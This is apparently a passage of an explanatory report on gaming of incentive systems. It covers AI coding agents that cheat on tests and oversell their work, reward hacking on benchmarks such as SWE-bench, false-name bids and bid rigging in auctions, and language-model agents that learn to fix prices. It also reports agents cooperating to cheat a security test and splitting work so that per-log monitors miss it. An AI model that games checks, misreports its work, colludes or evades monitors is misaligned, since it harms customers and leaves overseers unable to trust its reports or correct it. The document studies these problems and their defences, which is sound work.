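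At a rate of 2%, a programmer who starts ten sessions every working day would see a severe case about once a week. That rate is far below those many models reach in tests, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Transluce's covers only the worst behaviour. The data show that cheating carries over from tests to real use, but not whether more capable models cheat more.

Overselling is also hard for users to catch because they often rely on the agent's account of what it did. Asking the agent directly doesn't solve this, because models didn't consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked them about it. They also described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

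### The case for rebuilding checks

*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, argues that no fixed check can keep working as agents improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. A good check has to be cheap enough to use throughout training, faithful to what the principal wants, and robust against agents that try to exploit it. The team thinks most existing checks manage only two of these:

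| Check | Cheap | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests on a program | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| An AI judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

In the team's work on web pages, for example, the first AI judges scored a page from screenshots, the code, or both. Models in training learned to raise these scores by writing ever longer code. The team then built a judge that uses the page. One program plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, another carries them out in a real browser, and an AI model scores the recording. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and the pages scored better on separate test tasks. Rebuilding the judge made it both more faithful and more robust, so a developer doesn't always have to give up one for the other.

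The team also treats users as the most faithful judges of an agent's work, and as fairly robust ones. In its records of engineers using a coding assistant, 20.0% of replies after the first request were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. A neutral reply may mean that the work was fine or that the user hasn't yet noticed a problem, and an agent that oversells its work exploits this uncertainty.

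The theoretical part of the argument is weaker. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues in calling reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, but neither their theorem nor Wang and Huang's argument about tools proves that it is inevitable. The Qwen team adds Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. But a principal doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can accept only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification, and use a simple checker to verify each proof. The specification may still fail to capture what the principal wants.

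A principal can also combine checks. Suppose a test costs £1 and an expert's review costs £50. Testing every piece of work and sending a random 10% to an expert costs an average of £6 per piece. If the expert recognises all gaming, then by the deterrence condition gaming has no expected benefit once the penalty is at least nine times the gain. The combination is cheaper than having an expert review everything and harder to exploit than tests alone.

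It depends, however, on experts who can recognise gaming. They usually can when the work is a web page, but may not when it is a long research project or a program too large for anyone to read. More capable agents will do more of this larger work, and the case for constant rebuilding is much more convincing for it than for tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Whether repairs converge

Repeated repair may eventually leave few gaps, or agents may keep finding new ones as fast as the old ones are fixed. The recent history of coding tests looks more like the second. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, an improved selection of real software problems, in August 2024. By February 2026 it had abandoned the test because the problems were increasingly contaminated, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

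Four months later, Cursor found agents retrieving the answers to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a separate audit, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. By September, researchers in Shanghai had produced a corrected version, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), which closes four channels for reward hacking. One of the highest-ranked models scored 21.48 percentage points lower on this version than on the original.

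Some of these failures came from old gaps that people had left open. At the AI company Poolside, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% in one weekend, to about 64% on SWE-bench Pro, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, attributes the jump to task files that still contained the projects' version history. The maintainers of SWE-bench have removed later fixes from their own files, but Cursor was using copies made before that repair. A repair like this can work permanently if everyone who uses the test applies it. Europe's road test for cars also seems to have been a lasting repair.

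To find out whether repairs converge, researchers would need to keep every version of a check and run each new generation of agents against all of them. The most important figure is how often a new agent games the latest version before anyone repairs it again. If that rate falls from 20% to 10% to 5% over three generations, repairs are converging. If it stays at 20%, repairs are keeping pace, and if it rises, they are falling behind. Three generations are too few to be confident, because three different rates in random order would fall steadily one time in six. With five generations, the chance is one in 120.

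Cursor's figures for Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are only partial evidence on whether defences hold against more capable agents. They show that an unrepaired check became less reliable over three generations, but there is no matching count of cheating in the sealed version.

The tasks would also have to get harder as agents improve, so that each generation had about the same chance of succeeding honestly. This is becoming more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Researchers should record how much harm cheating does as well as how often it happens because, as AISI points out, more capable models may cheat in more damaging ways even if they don't cheat more often. Because models may recognise tests, researchers would also need to repeat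 Transluce's study on real sessions for each generation, using the same definitions.

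## What changes when agents collude or use false identities?

Most defences against gaming assume that each agent acts alone and under one name. A proof that a rule is strategyproof applies to a single agent changing its report, not to two agents who change their reports together or one agent who submits two reports under different names. Audits can have the same gap. An inspector who checks each firm's records separately may find nothing wrong, even though the firms have agreed which one will win.

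### False names in an auction of two items

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders state what each item and each combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner pays for the loss their presence causes the other bidders, which is the value the others could have had without the winner minus the value they get with the winner present. Like the second-price auction, it is strategyproof as long as everyone bids alone and under one name.

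*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows how a bidder can exploit this payment rule by also bidding under a second e-mail address. Suppose Ann values each of two paintings at £6 and the pair at £12. Ben offers £8 for the pair and nothing for either painting alone.

- **One name:** Ann wins both paintings. Without her, Ben would have had £8 of value, and with her he gets nothing, so she pays £8.
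- **Two names:** Ann bids £6 for one painting under each name. Together the bids beat Ben's £8. Without the first name, Ben would win and the others would have £8 of value. With it, they have £6, which is what the second name gets. The first name therefore pays £2. The second also pays £2, so Ann pays £4 in all.

The auctioneer counts the second name's £6 as a benefit to somebody else and takes it off the first name's bill. Larger false bids reduce the payments further. If each name bids £8, each pays nothing, because the other name's bid alone matches Ben's. Someone who valued the paintings at only £1 each could outbid Ben this way and get both for free. But if Ben bid £14 for the pair, that person would still win and have to pay £12.

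Yokoo and colleagues prove that no rule can resist both false names and false values while always giving the items to the people who value them most. The argument works with the same numbers:

1. Suppose Ann wants only the first painting, Carla wants only the second, and each would pay £6. Ben still offers £8 for the pair, so Ann and Carla should win. Ann would also win with any bid just above £2, so the rule can't charge her more than about £2, or she would gain by bidding less. The same is true of Carla.
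2. Now Carla is absent and Ann wants both paintings at £6 each. She could pose as two people and pay about £4, so the rule can't charge her more than that under one name.
3. Finally, suppose Ann values each painting at only £3. Ben should win, because £8 is more than £6. But Ann can claim to value them at £6 each and get both for about £4, so she gains by lying.

The problem arises because Ben wants both paintings or neither. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder never gains by using false names in a VCG auction if an extra item is worth less to the other bidders, as a group, when they already have more items. An auction of identical bottles of wine would usually meet this condition.

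*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) explains that buyers face the same problem when they need several suppliers for one job. Suppose the cheapest way to ship some goods has two legs, which cost £1 each to run, and the only other route costs £10. If one firm owns both legs, the buyer pays it £10 under the VCG rule. If that firm poses as two, each appears essential to the cheaper route, so the buyer pays each £9, or £18 in total, even though the other route costs only £10.

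### Defences against false identities

The most direct defence is to make bidders prove who they are. This takes honest bidders' time, reduces their privacy and excludes people without the right documents. A determined bidder can still place extra bids through a relative or a new company. Checking identities is therefore more practical for a few large contracts than for millions of online accounts.

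Ann's second name saves her £4, so an entry fee of more than £4 per name would remove the gain. It would also turn away honest bidders who expected to gain less than the fee. A deposit is easier on them because the organiser keeps it only from bidders caught using several names. By the deterrence condition, a £16 deposit outweighs a £4 gain only if the organiser catches at least 20% of the people who use extra names.

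The organiser can also change the rule and sell the two paintings only as a pair. Ann then can't split her bid and has to pay £8. But when Ann and Carla want one painting each, neither can outbid Ben, so Ben wins the pair and the sale creates £8 of value instead of £12. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), an earlier paper by Yokoo's team, proposes a rule that resists false names and did better in simulations than always selling everything together, though it still doesn't guarantee the best allocation.

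A rule that resists false names may still be vulnerable to collusion between real participants. In another example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two items at £10 and £9, the other values them at £9 and £10, and each values the pair at £18. If both are honest, each wins their favourite item and pays £8. If each pretends to want only their favourite, they don't compete for the same item and both pay nothing. Neither bidder could have gained by using false names here, but colluding saves them £16 in total.

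Organisers can try to break up such partnerships by rewarding anyone who reports a partner. This does not work against one person who runs all the false names, because they have no partner to report them.

### Bid rigging and the pattern of losing bids

When firms rig the bidding for a public contract, they usually choose the winner beforehand. The others submit high bids to make the auction look competitive. In *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (1993), the economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona used these losing bids to detect a cartel among firms bidding for highway contracts on Long Island, New York.

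An honest bidder bases its bid on its costs, whether it wins or loses. A firm with idle equipment should tend to bid less than one that is already busy. A cartel member's fake bid only has to be higher than the bid of the cartel's chosen winner, so it need not reflect the firm's costs. Porter and Zona estimated how firms' circumstances affected who bid lowest, then checked whether the same factors explained the order of the losing bids. Those factors explained the order for the competitive firms but not for the suspected cartel.

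The test requires information about costs and some idea of which firms to suspect. A careful cartel could also defeat it by having every member work out an honest bid and add 20%, which would keep the bids in the same order as honest bids.

Newer tests measure how close the bids are. *Collusion in Public Procurement*, an overview from the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that losing bids close to the winning bid are suspiciously rare in some auctions. If a firm keeps winning at £100,000 when the next bid is £105,000, it could charge £104,000 and still win. A competing firm would learn to raise its bid, but a cartel may leave the gap so that its chosen winner doesn't lose by accident.

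Cartels also take turns winning, or leave each contract with the firm that already holds it. Honest firms can produce similar patterns, since a firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines auctions in which the top two bids nearly tied. Between honest firms, such close auctions are decided almost entirely by luck, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be equally likely to hold the existing contract. If the narrow winner is usually the existing contractor, the firms probably arranged the result. A cartel that closed the gap between its bids to pass the other test would create more of these near-ties.

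### Leniency for the first to confess

Suspicious bids can justify an investigation, but they seldom prove that the bidders agreed to collude. Leniency programmes can produce witnesses and documents by letting the first cartel member who confesses escape punishment. The US Department of Justice has run its programme in roughly its present form since 1993.

Suppose each of two firms gains £100 from collusion and loses £400 if convicted, and investigators have a 10% chance of catching them unaided. Collusion then brings each firm £50 on average. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would lose £400, so neither does. With leniency, a firm that confesses first gives up the gain but pays no penalty. If it stays silent and there is a chance r that its partner confesses, it expects

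50(1 − r) − 400r = 50 − 450r.

This is negative once r exceeds 1/9, so a firm that thinks its partner has even a 12% chance of confessing should confess first. Leniency can therefore break up a cartel that investigators would probably never have found.

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of American cartels rose just after the 1993 reform and later fell below their previous level. This fits a programme that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Leniency also lowers the penalty for a firm that plans to collude for a while and then confess, but restricting it to the first firm to confess limits this problem.

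### AI agents that learn to keep prices high

Competition is an incentive system. The law lets firms keep their profits because they usually have to serve customers well to earn them. Sellers who stop competing can raise their profits without serving customers well. Human cartels normally need to communicate, but AI agents can reach the same result without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though such algorithms need long training.

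Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without special training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, and the agents couldn't exchange messages. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

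The agents seem to have set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one, its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sellers who use such agents may not know that the agents are colluding. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

The effect depends on who is competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar experiments with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient, by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted:

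| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
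| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between the agents usually lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding a third seller didn't help customers either. These are small artificial markets, so the percentages are a poor guide to real shops.

Agents that can send messages sometimes form cartels openly. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded more when they could write to each other. Oversight reduced collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could still continue it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's business simulations.

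The agents aren't always good at colluding. In the double auctions, the sellers often made less profit when they colluded more. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another Andon Labs test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals by e-mail and soon sold below it.

### Detection without an agreement

Competition authorities usually look for evidence that firms agreed to fix prices. When agents have only reacted to each other's prices, authorities have no message to find and no conspirator to offer leniency to. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine language models that reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion either.

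One alternative is to check whether each seller behaves as a competitor would. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit of the data that a pricing algorithm collects. The audit measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Suppose two sellers each have costs of £6 an item, charge £10 and sell 50 items a day, making £200 a day each. If one could have taken all 100 customers by charging £9.50, it would have made £350, so its regret is £150 a day. A seller that keeps giving up that much profit isn't competing, though the cause may be a poor algorithm rather than collusion.

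The audit depends on knowing the seller's costs. If the regulator can't rule out a cost of £9.40, charging £10 looks sensible, because a seller with that cost would earn £30 a day at £10 but only £10 a day at £9.50. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines whether regulators can detect collusion without cost and demand data by studying how algorithms respond to prices. The algorithms in the 2020 experiments punished a rival's price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. A regulator with access to an algorithm could show it a price cut and check whether it responds the same way.

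Some coordination can't be seen in any single agent's record. Suppose two builders each bid £90 or £100 for a job, with equal probability. If they choose independently, the lower bid averages £92.50. If they always match their bids, it averages £95, but each builder still bids each price half the time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of one agent's bids can detect this kind of coordination. The paper also reports that copies of the same AI model made slightly correlated bids, while different models made almost uncorrelated ones.

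An auditor therefore has to compare agents, but honest agents may also act alike because they react to the same news. In the real auctions that Xu and colleagues studied, honest bidders were so strongly correlated that a test with few false positives would detect only very close coordination.

Collusion can also make AI agents harder to monitor. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. When agents can divide the work, a monitor that reads each log separately may find only steps that look harmless.

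Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should judge the prices, because high prices harm customers regardless of intent. Regulators can also make coordination harder in advance by restricting the data that sellers share and encouraging them to use different algorithms. Differences in data and in algorithms each lowered prices in the experiments, and neither remedy requires proof of an agreement.

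### Gaming when many parties train one model

Federated learning lets many organisations train one AI model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can't inspect the records or the training, so it rewards each hospital according to how well its changes score on a test. A hospital can tune its changes to the test, or register under several names to collect several rewards.

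*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures the damage with a "price of gaming", the share of the model's true value that gaming destroys. If the model would diagnose 90% of patients correctly with honest participants but only 72% with gaming, the price of gaming is 20%.

Some cooperation between participants is useful, such as sharing information that makes the model more accurate, but it may set off alarms meant for collusion. Penalties therefore need to be high enough to deter gaming but low enough to keep useful cooperation worthwhile. Suppose gaming earns a hospital £4,000 more than honest work and leads to 0.4 more flagged violations on average. To deter gaming, the fine per flagged violation must exceed £10,000. If useful cooperation earns £3,000 and leads to 0.2 more flagged violations, it remains worthwhile up to a fine of £15,000, so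 any fine between the two amounts works.

Kim and colleagues state that the lower limit never exceeds the upper one, but their proof doesn't establish this. If cooperation earned only £1,000, hospitals would abandon it at a fine of £5,000, and no fine could deter gaming without also ending cooperation. The server would then need a detector that flags gaming more often or cooperation less often.

The server also has to decide whom to audit. Kim and colleagues offer a simple rule for allocating a limited audit budget to the participants with the most scope for gaming. They prove that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Guarantees of this size usually come from choosing audits one at a time, each time adding the one that would catch the most gaming missed by the earlier choices. If two hospitals would probably cheat in the same way, such a rule tends to select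 only one of them before moving on to other participants.

Kim and colleagues also recommend combining public tests with private ones, and warn that changing penalties can drive some participants away, whose departure may prompt others to leave. They tested their framework in simulations and on a standard set of clothing images. In these tests, participants had no real money at stake and no reason to invent new ways to cheat.
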